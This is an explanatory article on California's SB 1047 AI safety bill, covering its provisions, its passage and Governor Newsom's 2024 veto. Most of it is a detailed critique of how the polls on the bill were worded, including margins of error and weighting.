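# Voter polls, the AI lab employees' letter and the veto of California's SB 1047

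## What SB 1047 would have done and how it was vetoed

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Congress had passed no comparable law. The bill would have applied to any AI company doing business in California, wherever it was based. It would mainly have covered frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable AI models.

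### Which models the bill covered

The bill covered AI models based on the scale of their training, not their use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses sent to the governor, defined a "covered model" as one whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also defined a large computing cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At exactly that speed, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they get much less than the theoretical speed out of their chips.

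The bill set two separate thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Press accounts usually gave only the dollar figures. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, described a bill about companies that spend $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one. That summary is fair for most purposes, but it omits the computing threshold from each test. A $12 million fine-tuning job that used only 10^25 operations would not have produced a new covered model.

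From 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year to reflect technical developments. The dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation, so a startup with a small training budget would have remained outside the law whatever the agency decided.

### What developers would have had to do

Most of the duties referred back to one term, "critical harm". It covered four kinds of event, if a covered model caused them or materially enabled them:

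- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

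Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public elsewhere did not count.

The bill would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. It also had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy under its control. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. That limit mattered to companies such as Meta, which publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters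 needed to run a model.

Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care that a sensible person in the same position would take. It does not require proof that a product is safe. The bill named four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A lab with visibly weaker precautions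 than its competitors would have had difficulty defending itself.

From 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had duties, including identifying any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

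Under the whistleblower provisions, developers could not have stopped employees from taking safety concerns to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, or retaliated against those who did. The provisions would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers. Employees could have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any model, even one too small for the rest of the bill to cover, and even if the company had broken no law.

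The Attorney General would have enforced the bill by suing for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only skipped its audit could have faced a court order but not these penalties.

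The bill would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations, and a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the legislature later funded it. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. Those promises were voluntary, and nobody could have sued a company under this kind of statute for breaking them, so the main thing the bill would have added was legal force.

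### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill had most of its eventual outline by 2 April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes safeguards for developers and suppliers of computing power, a state oversight body and a public computing cluster. According to LegiScan's *Votes*, the full Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting, and two Assembly committees then approved it by 8–0 on 18 June and 9–1 on 2 July.

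Wiener amended the bill substantially in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), the changes included removing a perjury penalty and altering the legal standard for developers. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16. The Senate had to vote again because the text had changed, and it approved the amended version on 29 August by 30 to 9.

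Those last two tallies come from the official action history, which FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* reproduce. Other sources give different counts. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg on the evening of the Assembly vote, gave 41–9, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* repeated that figure a month later. Wiener's office announced 49–15 for the Assembly in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and then 29–9 for the Senate.

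The bill passed on any of these counts, which probably differ because they were taken at different times. Forty-one votes is the smallest possible majority in the 80-seat Assembly, so reporters may have taken the count when the bill reached 41. Members can also change their votes after a roll call. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for 28 August lists several such changes on other bills, and one member switching from aye to no would turn 49–15 into 48–16.

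SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to act. He vetoed it on the 29th. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected chiefly that the bill regulated models by their size rather than by the risks of their use. Vetoes were not rare that session. He rejected 183 bills, 18 percent of those put before him, according to a CalMatters count cited in KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*.

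The legislature could have overridden the governor's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), which lists SB 1047 as item 62, puts the Senate's requirement at 27 votes. The bill had won 30 there in August, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 needed. Even those totals probably overstate the chance of an override, because overruling a Democratic governor is much riskier politically for a Democratic legislator than voting for a bill, and California's legislature rarely overrides vetoes. The deadline passed on 30 November without an override.

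The technology industry had split unevenly over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, gave it what Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) called cautious support. The Chamber of Commerce and several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, urged a veto. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, equally prominent computer scientists, opposed it. The bill's official sponsors, the outside groups that promote a bill in Sacramento alongside its author, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organization Encode Justice.

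### Reading the polls and the veto

Pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047 several times in 2024, and anyone weighing their results against the governor's decision needs a few terms.

The *margin of error* is how far chance in drawing the sample would usually move a poll figure. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, this comes to about 3 percentage points either way, and chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points between two such polls. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. The formula covers only chance. The result can be off by far more than the margin of error if a question describes a bill in flattering words, or if the people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse, and a larger sample will not help.

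A *likely voter* is a respondent who the pollster thinks will probably vote in the coming election. Pollsters judge this from what people say they intend to do, official records of whether they voted before, or both. Likely voters are a narrower group than registered voters and much narrower than all adults, so polls of these groups can have different results even with identical questions.

*Salience* is how much an issue affects voters' judgment of politicians, regardless of which side they take. AI safety has almost no salience for a voter who tells a pollster that she strongly supports AI safety rules but then chooses a governor entirely on housing and crime.

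Public opinion *constrains* a decision if the official would have decided differently had opinion been different. This counterfactual test is stricter than asking whether policy matches opinion. A governor who signs a popular bill he would have signed anyway has not been constrained. Nor does a veto of a popular bill prove that opinion had no influence, since the governor might have signed it if support had been stronger or voters had cared more. Applying the test to SB 1047 means estimating what the governor would have done if Californians had felt differently about the bill, which nobody can observe directly.

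Newsom vetoed the bill even though most polls of Californians found majority support for it and more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement backing it. Did public opinion fail to constrain him, and if so, how much can we learn about AI policy in general from one veto?

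## Polls that described the bill from one side

Three polls in 2024 put support for SB 1047, or for a proposal closely matching it, at 77, 78 and 28 percent. Sponsors of the bill commissioned the first two, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the third. Each pollster described the bill using only one side's arguments or framing.

David Binder Research ran the first poll in May. That August, Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the client was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's official sponsors. The firm's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found that 55 percent of likely voters strongly supported the proposal and another 22 percent supported it less strongly. Overall, 82 percent of Democrats supported it, as did 73 percent of Republicans and 73 percent of independents.

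YouGov polled registered voters across the United States in September, while the bill was on Governor Newsom's desk. Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the poll and reported the results in its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

The low figure came from the firm Bold Decision, whose partner Adam Rosenblatt published it in a memo to "interested parties". The memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), did not name a client. But the Chamber publicized the poll and defended its wording, and CalChamber's *The People’s Voice* (2024) lists Bold Decision as one of two firms that ran the Chamber's own annual voter poll that November.

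| Pollster | Promoted by | Dates (2024) | Respondents | Margin of error | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters, by phone and online | ±3.5 | 77% | not given | not given |
| Bold Decision | California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters, online | ±3.1 | 28% | 46% | 26% neutral |
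| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters, online | ±3.1 | 78% | 12% | 10% not sure |

### The wording that supporters used

In three sentences, Binder described a proposal that would require companies developing "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" to test them for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could cause "catastrophic harm to society", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The Attorney General could hold a company accountable if it failed to test its systems or add the safeguards. Binder's examples of catastrophic harm were disruption of the financial system, a shutdown of the power grid and the creation of biological weapons.

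YouGov used the same three sentences almost word for word, after explaining that California's legislature had passed a bill that could have national effects. The close match between 77 and 78 percent is weaker evidence than it looks because the two pollsters gave different groups of people nearly the same description.

Most of the description was accurate. SB 1047 required testing before release, and its $100 million threshold limited it to the most powerful systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for a June hearing, described the covered models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill's definition of critical infrastructure would include the power grid and the financial system, though it named neither, because it covered anything whose loss would have a debilitating effect on physical security, economic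 security, public health or safety. The description was too narrow in one detail, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, while the pollsters mentioned only "California companies".

The description left out the bill's most demanding parts, above all the ban on releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a much stronger rule than a duty to add safeguards. It also omitted the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the size of the penalties. Neither pollster mentioned any costs to companies or the state, or that anyone opposed the bill. The word "reasonable" probably raised support too, because in ordinary speech it expresses approval rather than a legal standard, and few people will say they oppose reasonable precautions against biological weapons.

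The sponsors used the same language in their campaign. On the day of the veto, an official of the youth group Encode Justice warned of catastrophic harm from AI and gave the same three examples in the same order. His statement appears in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

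That release also included "77% of California voters" in the coalition supporting SB 1047, alongside unions, academics and employees of AI companies. Eleven days earlier, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) described the same 77 percent as "favoring the bill". But Binder had asked in May about a proposal, and his firm's memo never mentions SB 1047. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions dated after his poll, from 5 June to 22 August.

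Voters who supported the proposal in the May poll had reacted only to a short, favorable description. Some of them may never have heard of SB 1047, and counting them as members of a coalition greatly overstates their commitment. The August amendments are a smaller problem with citing the poll. The final bill kept testing, safeguards and enforcement by the Attorney General, and the amendments mostly loosened its other requirements, so someone who liked the proposal in May had little reason to dislike the bill in September.

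### YouGov's 80 percent

YouGov's second question asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. Eighty percent chose "sign it" and 20 percent chose "reject it". Economic Security Project Action put the 80 percent figure in its headline.

On the first question, 10 percent answered "not sure". The second question left out that option, so people with no opinion had to pick a side. YouGov counted their guesses the same as firm views, which inflates the figure for signing. A survey respondent quoted in *Estimating Public Opinion from Surveys*, a study of "don't know" options in policy questions, called an answer given under the same pressure "forced and therefore invalid".

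If the first question is the baseline, the inflation was only about 2 points, from 78 to 80 percent. It may have been larger, because some people who liked the bill might still have been unsure whether the governor should sign it. In July, the AI Policy Institute, a polling group that favors regulation, asked Californians whose arguments about SB 1047 they agreed with, and 27 percent chose "not sure" (AIPI, 2024).

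Support, the sponsors' headline number, rose from 78 to 80 percent between YouGov's two questions. Opposition rose more, from 12 to 20 percent, so supporters' lead shrank from 66 points to 60.

The other problem with the YouGov poll is that it covered the whole country. About one American in nine lives in California, so a typical national sample of 1,136 would include only around 125 Californians, and results for them alone would have a margin of error of about 9 points. YouGov weighted its sample by broad census region, which would not make those Californians representative of their state.

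Californians could have been more or less likely to support the bill than other Americans. They vote more Democratic than the country as a whole, and Democrats were the bill's strongest supporters in Binder's poll. But Californians also had more to lose if regulation drove away jobs or tax revenue. Newsom did not need the support of voters in other states to stay governor.

### The wording that the Chamber promoted

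Bold Decision's respondents read about the benefits of AI before they read about SB 1047. Rosenblatt told them that California had long been a leader in technology, and that experts estimated AI could bring $400 billion in investment and "up to 11 million new jobs" to the state within five years. California has about 18 million payroll jobs in total. He then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80 percent called it very or somewhat important.

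The next question introduced SB 1047 with four claims, which can be checked against the California Legislature's amended text of 3 July, the version current during the poll.

First, respondents read that the law would create a state regulatory agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The July text did create a new body, the Frontier Model Division, to review companies' compliance reports and issue guidance and standards. It could also change the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. But developers only had to "consider" its guidance and did not need its permission to train or release a model. The Assembly committee said in June that the bill did not create a licensing system.

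Second, respondents read that "small startup companies" might face fines in the tens of millions of dollars. A repeat violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train could have led to a fine of up to $30 million, so the amount was realistic for a large developer, but a small startup can't spend $100 million training one model.

The July text could have applied to a smaller company in one way, if the company fine-tuned someone else's covered model with enough computing power. The text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so a startup that did this would have taken on a developer's duties. Even then, if a court had based the penalty on a fine-tuning cost of $10 million, the 10 percent cap for a first violation would have limited it to $1 million.

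Third, the poll described these fines as penalties for startups that did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats". This was misleading because the fines were for breaking duties written into the bill, and the Attorney General would have had to win them in court.

The question's last claim was that "some say" regulations like SB 1047 could lead companies to leave the state, taking investment and jobs with them. Opponents did make this argument, but the question omitted that the bill would still have covered a company that moved its headquarters if it did business in California.

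The question also left out the bill's purpose. It did not mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm, so respondents who knew nothing about SB 1047 read only about its alleged drawbacks. Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, told Lovely that the wording came directly from the bill and pointed to its financial penalties. Her answer defends the size of the fines, but not the claims about who would pay them and why.

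Lovely's rebuttal was slightly too generous to the bill as it stood during the poll. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. In the July text, that condition applied to orders such as shutting down a model, but not to fines. According to Tech Policy Press, amendments announced on 15 August narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. They also scrapped the Frontier Model Division and changed the fine-tuning threshold to protect startups. The Chamber was still promoting the poll in late August, after the amendments had removed the new agency mentioned in its question.

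In his summary, Rosenblatt wrote that voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five questions in his memo measured whether voters believed this. The voters had only read the claim before giving their view of the bill.

### Was the Chamber's survey a push poll?

In Lovely's article, *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, Senator Wiener called the Chamber's wording "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill".

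Pollsters use "push poll" for something more specific than a biased survey. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) defines it as telemarketing disguised as research, meant to change the views of large numbers of voters instead of measuring them. The callers often ring many thousands of people, ask only one or a few questions and hide who they are. Insights Association's *Push polls* puts the typical call at 30 to 60 seconds. Political consultants and pollsters of both parties have accepted this definition since the mid-1990s, according to Inside Elections' *Don't Call it a Push Poll*.

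By that definition, the Chamber's survey was not a push poll. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people, within the range of 400 to 1,500 that AAPOR considers typical of genuine surveys, and Rosenblatt put his name to the results. California has more than 20 million registered voters, so turning a thousand of them against the bill would have achieved little. The survey was more likely meant to influence people in Sacramento. The Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter just before the final floor votes and did not at first publish the full results.

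"Push question" is a better term than "push poll", and a Democratic strategist quoted by Lovely also used it. Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017) explains that real surveys can contain such questions, often to test how well a campaign message works. AAPOR accepts message testing, even with harsh wording, but asks whether the questions include false or misleading statements. The Chamber's question does, in its claims about small startups and bureaucrats' orders.

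Binder and YouGov also asked push questions, in the sense that they gave respondents reasons to support the bill and none to oppose it. Binder asked again after telling voters more about the proposal's "core provisions", and support rose to 82 percent. The two firms' descriptions were largely true, so their questions were more honest than the Chamber's, but not much better at showing what voters would think after hearing the other side.

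### How wording could produce a 49-point gap

Binder found 77 percent support among likely California voters and Bold Decision found 28 percent, a gap of 49 points. Sampling error would usually account for no more than about 5 points of that. A drop this large between May and August is implausible, though opinion might have shifted somewhat. YouGov used Binder's wording in September and found 78 percent support, and its use of a national sample is unlikely to explain so high a figure if support in California had fallen that far.

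Experiments show that wording alone can change poll results substantially. In a split-sample experiment, a pollster randomly gives half the respondents one version of a question and half another, so any large difference in the answers must come from the wording. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021) describes a survey from January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. When asked about military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule, 68 percent favored it and 25 percent opposed it. When the question added that US forces "might suffer thousands of casualties", support fell to 43 percent and opposition rose to 48 percent.

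One added clause therefore moved support by 25 points on an issue that dominated the news. The SB 1047 questions differed in almost every way. Binder's respondents heard about the dangers the bill might prevent, while Bold Decision's heard about the harm it might do. Single words can also matter. Pew reports that Americans are much more willing to expand "assistance to the poor" than "welfare". The phrases "reasonable safeguards" and "state bureaucrats" probably had similar effects.

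Wording also matters more when people know little about a subject. According to HuffPost's *Contradictory Iran Polls Show Why It Matters How You Ask*, Pew's researchers made this point about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after their poll and one by the Washington Post and ABC News produced conflicting results. Few voters follow state bills on AI, so the pollster's description was probably most of what many respondents knew about SB 1047.

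The order of the questions may have lowered Bold Decision's figure further. Pew warns that earlier questions can affect later answers, and these respondents had just said that they wanted California to lead in AI. The "neutral" option also let people avoid taking a side, but it cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 26 percent who chose it had supported the bill, support would have reached only 54 percent. Nobody randomly assigned voters to the two descriptions, so it is impossible to divide the 49-point gap precisely between the wording, the earlier questions and the answer options.

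Support for SB 1047 among voters who had heard both sides probably lay somewhere between 28 and 77 percent, and neither figure is a good estimate of what Californians thought of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports support above 60 percent in a poll that AIPI worded together with a critic of the bill. Even in the Chamber's poll, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill after reading only about fines, bureaucrats and departing companies.

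## Polls that gave voters both sides

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians on SB 1047 four times in the summer and early autumn of 2024, and a majority supported the bill every time. In at least two of those polls, respondents read arguments for and against the bill before taking a position. Researchers at three California universities also found majority support that September, in a poll that neither side is known to have commissioned.

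AIPI had a stake in the result. Daniel Colson founded it to campaign for oversight of AI, and *New Poll*, the press release for its July survey, includes a statement of purpose about using polls to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI had also worked with the youth group Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* presents their joint survey on SB 294, the bill that preceded SB 1047. A campaigning group can still run an honest poll, and AIPI published enough of its wording for outsiders to judge whether it did.

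### AIPI's three summer polls

AIPI questioned 1,000 Californians online on 9 July for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Respondents read about a law that would make developers of advanced AI run safety tests and hold them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions". They then read a summary of each side's case. Fifty-nine percent supported the bill, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were not sure.

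Support was 71 percent among Democrats, 51 percent among independents and 44 percent among Republicans. In May, David Binder Research had found 73 percent support among Republicans with a one-sided question. The polls differed in other ways, but opponents' warnings about red tape may well have appealed most to Republicans. AIPI's press release obscured the party gap by leaving out the Republican figure and describing support as "even higher" among Democrats and independents, although support among independents was below the overall 59 percent.

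Later in the same survey, AIPI asked whether Newsom should sign the bill if it passed. Fifty-two percent said he should sign it, 14 percent said he should veto it and 34 percent were not sure. The 52 percent figure is probably closer than YouGov's 80 percent to the share of Californians who wanted him to sign.

AIPI's *Poll* of 4 and 5 August found 65 percent support and 25 percent opposition. Anthropic was then asking for amendments, and Colson used the results to argue against them. Respondents read both sides' arguments during the survey, but the release does not give the wording of the question that produced the 65 percent figure.

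Support rose from 59 to 65 percent, but opposition rose almost as much, from 20 to 25 percent. Supporters' lead therefore barely changed, from 39 points to 40. The share of people who were undecided changed most, falling from 22 percent to about 10.

AIPI released a third result on 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill. Gardiner and Korte (2024), in *Newsom’s scaled-back surrogate role*, an edition of Politico's California newsletter, reported 70 percent support. They wrote that AIPI described a bill to require safety tests and create liability for "catastrophic harm", which resembles the opening of the July question. They did not mention any opposing arguments or give the share of voters opposed. The 70 percent may have come from a two-sided question, but the report does not show whether it did.

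### Was "fear mongering" a fair summary?

In July, AIPI gave opponents slightly more space than supporters, 55 words to 47. Respondents read opponents' claims that the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, push companies out of California, and do the most harm to small developers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. Opponents did make all these arguments. But AIPI also told respondents that opponents "say that supporters of the bill are fear mongering".

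Some opponents argued that supporters exaggerated the danger. In ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, Todd O'Boyle of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress said the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world". He objected to restricting California's leading industry over "a theoretical scenario".

O'Boyle was dismissive, but his point was that nobody had shown these catastrophes were likely. "Fear mongering" turns that point into an accusation about supporters' motives. Respondents who dislike name-calling could have sided against the opponents without considering whether the risks were real. AIPI's summary of the supporters' case contained no matching insult and covered only cyberattacks, biological weapons and the need for precautions.

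AIPI also left out the opponents' more detailed objections. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Chamber of Progress complained that an earlier version of the bill made developers certify a model as safe before they began testing it. It also argued that developers would have to foresee harms caused by any user of any app built on their model.

Leaving out legal objections like these is easier to defend, because the two sides disagreed about what the bill required and a pollster can hardly settle such disputes in a short question. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) says opponents misdescribed several provisions, including the perjury penalty and the shutdown requirement.

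AIPI's results suggest that its summary understated the opponents' case. In early August, 25 percent of respondents opposed the bill, but only 16 percent agreed most with the opponents' arguments as AIPI summarized them, which again mentioned fear-mongering. So at least 9 percent of respondents, more than a third of those against the bill, opposed it without siding with those arguments. Some may have had other reasons, and some may have found the summary off-putting.

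The July summary was therefore fair in the subjects it covered but not in its tone. The 59 percent figure is still much better evidence than the results of the one-sided polls, because respondents learned that California might lose companies and innovation because of the bill.

### The poll that a critic helped write

Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, was a critic of SB 1047. After people criticized the earlier polls, he and Colson wrote a new set of questions. AIPI put them to 1,018 likely California voters online on 13 and 14 September, while the final bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, and reported a margin of error of 3.5 points.

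The first question described the bill in drier language than AIPI had used in July. Respondents read the bill's full title and learned that developers would have to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. They also read that the bill would create a state board to regulate large models and let the Attorney General sue over violations.

The poll then presented the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power within the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons came last. Sixty-two percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

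Respondents then read fuller arguments and chose the side they agreed with more. Opponents were now also quoted as saying that AI laws should deal with current harms and that the national government should handle long-term risks. Supporters led by 54 percent to 28.

In another question, AIPI named people and organizations on each side. The supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society groups, and many startups and investors. The bill's lead among voters shrank to 48 percent in favor and 33 percent against, with 19 percent unsure.

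| What respondents had to choose | All voters | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62–25 | 68 in support | 58 in support | 53 in support |
| Which side's fuller arguments they agreed with more | 54–28 | 61–24 | not given | 46–35 |
| Which side they agreed with more, with backers and opponents named | 48–33 | 50–32 | 45–28 | 47–38 |

AIPI based its headline, that 2.5 times more voters supported the bill than opposed it, on the first result. The ratio of supporters to opponents was about 1.5 on the question with named backers.

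Even the first question was not perfectly balanced. A title that begins "Safe and Secure Innovation" slightly favors the bill, and biological weapons are more vivid than market concentration. The question also left out jobs and companies leaving the state, which were central to the Chamber of Commerce's message. But the mention of audits, a new state board and lawsuits made the bill sound more burdensome than it had in AIPI's July question.

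Ball's help seems to have affected answers about the arguments more than answers about the bill itself. The share of voters siding with the opponents' arguments rose from 16 percent in both July and early August to 28 percent in September. Between early August and September, opposition to the bill stayed at 25 percent and support fell by only 3 points. The "fear mongering" summary probably made the opponents look less persuasive than they were, without changing the main result much.

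AIPI's announcement does not quote Ball, so the account of how the two men agreed on the wording comes from AIPI and other supporters of the bill. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that relies on anonymous sources among those supporters, calls the poll an "adversarial collaboration". This is a study that opponents in a dispute design together so that neither can later blame the method.

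After the veto, Ball told Lawfare's podcast that requiring companies to be open about their safety plans was a good idea. He also conceded, in a passage quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post, that public sentiment might make a broad "anti-AI" coalition "the path of least resistance" for the bill's supporters. He evidently did not think the public opposed regulation, but he did not endorse the 62 percent figure in either remark.

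### Why the supporters' share fell from 62 to 48 percent

The first question measured support for the bill and the later two measured agreement with each side, so the fall does not show that 14 percent of voters changed their minds about SB 1047. A voter could support the bill and still think its opponents had the better arguments, or be unsure who was right. To measure changes of mind, AIPI would have had to ask the first question again at the end, and it reported no such result.

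It is also hard to tell how much the names mattered, because the question that listed them added new arguments, including that the bill's language was vague and that its requirements would burden startups most. Respondents had also already read the earlier arguments. To measure the names' effect, AIPI could have shown them to a random half of its sample, as in the split-sample experiments that Pew Research Center describes.

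Between the question with fuller arguments and the one with names, support fell by 11 points among Democrats and rose by 1 point among Republicans. Pelosi and Breed, the best-known opponents on the list, were Democrats, while Musk, who was listed as a supporter, had endorsed Donald Trump in July. Voters who know little about a subject often follow politicians they trust, and some Democrats may have done that here. But the list of supporters also included a large union and a legislature with a Democratic majority, so the party signals were mixed.

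The sequence suggests that support was soft. Supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15 as respondents learned more about the dispute. Of the 14 points that supporters lost, 8 went to opponents and 6 to people who took neither side. A long advertising campaign might have narrowed the lead further, or supporters might have won some voters back with their own advertising. A single online survey cannot reproduce such a campaign, but supporters were still ahead after respondents had read the names and arguments on both sides.

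### The university poll

Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), California State University, Long Beach, and Cal Poly Pomona polled 1,685 likely voters from 12 to 25 September. A research center at Cal State Long Beach sponsored the survey. *Poll* (Hetrick, 2024), USC's announcement of the results, reported that 56.9 percent supported SB 1047 and 14.7 percent opposed it. That left about 28 percent undecided.

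The poll is valuable because it did not come from a group campaigning over the bill. It was a general election survey that also asked about the races for president and Senate, ballot measures and possible candidates for governor. Its sample also seems to have been politically representative. After the researchers pressed undecided voters to choose, Kamala Harris led Trump by 57.7 percent to 35.5 in California, and in November she won the state by about 58 percent to 38.

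Its weakness is that the published accounts omit the exact question on SB 1047. Hetrick described the bill as one that would require developers of advanced AI models "to adopt safety measures", but did not present those words as the poll's wording. Korte and Gardiner (2024), in *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now*, gave only the results. If respondents read only a one-line description like Hetrick's, the question leaned toward the bill. The poll therefore counts as independent but not two-sided.

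In the university poll, 57 percent of respondents supported the bill, 5 points lower than in the poll by AIPI and Ball, but opposition was also 10 points lower. Among respondents who took a side, 79 percent supported the bill, compared with 71 percent in the AIPI and Ball poll. The lower support mainly reflects a larger share of undecided respondents.

Korte and Gardiner published the result on 30 September, the day after the veto. Newsom could have known about AIPI's polls when he decided, but this poll was not yet public.

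### What a margin of 5.2 points implies

AIPI gave a margin of error of 5.2 points for its 1,000 respondents in July. A simple random sample of that size with an even split has a margin of about 3.1 points.

The likely reason is weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population, and AIPI adjusted for education, gender, race, how attentively people took the survey, and the 2020 election result. When a few people count for a lot, the result depends more on who they happen to be, which makes it less precise. The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same margin of error.

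Solving the margin-of-error formula for n, with an even split (p = 0.5) and the margin written as 0.052, gives

n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.052² ≈ 355

AIPI's 1,000 interviews in July were therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 355 people. The same calculation gives 400 people for its early August poll and 784 for the September poll with Ball, which was much more precise with only 18 more respondents.

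Pollsters normally account for weighting when they calculate a margin of error. *Californians and Their Government* (2024), a Public Policy Institute of California survey from the same September, gives an adjusted margin of 3.7 points for 1,071 likely voters, which corresponds to an effective sample of about 700.

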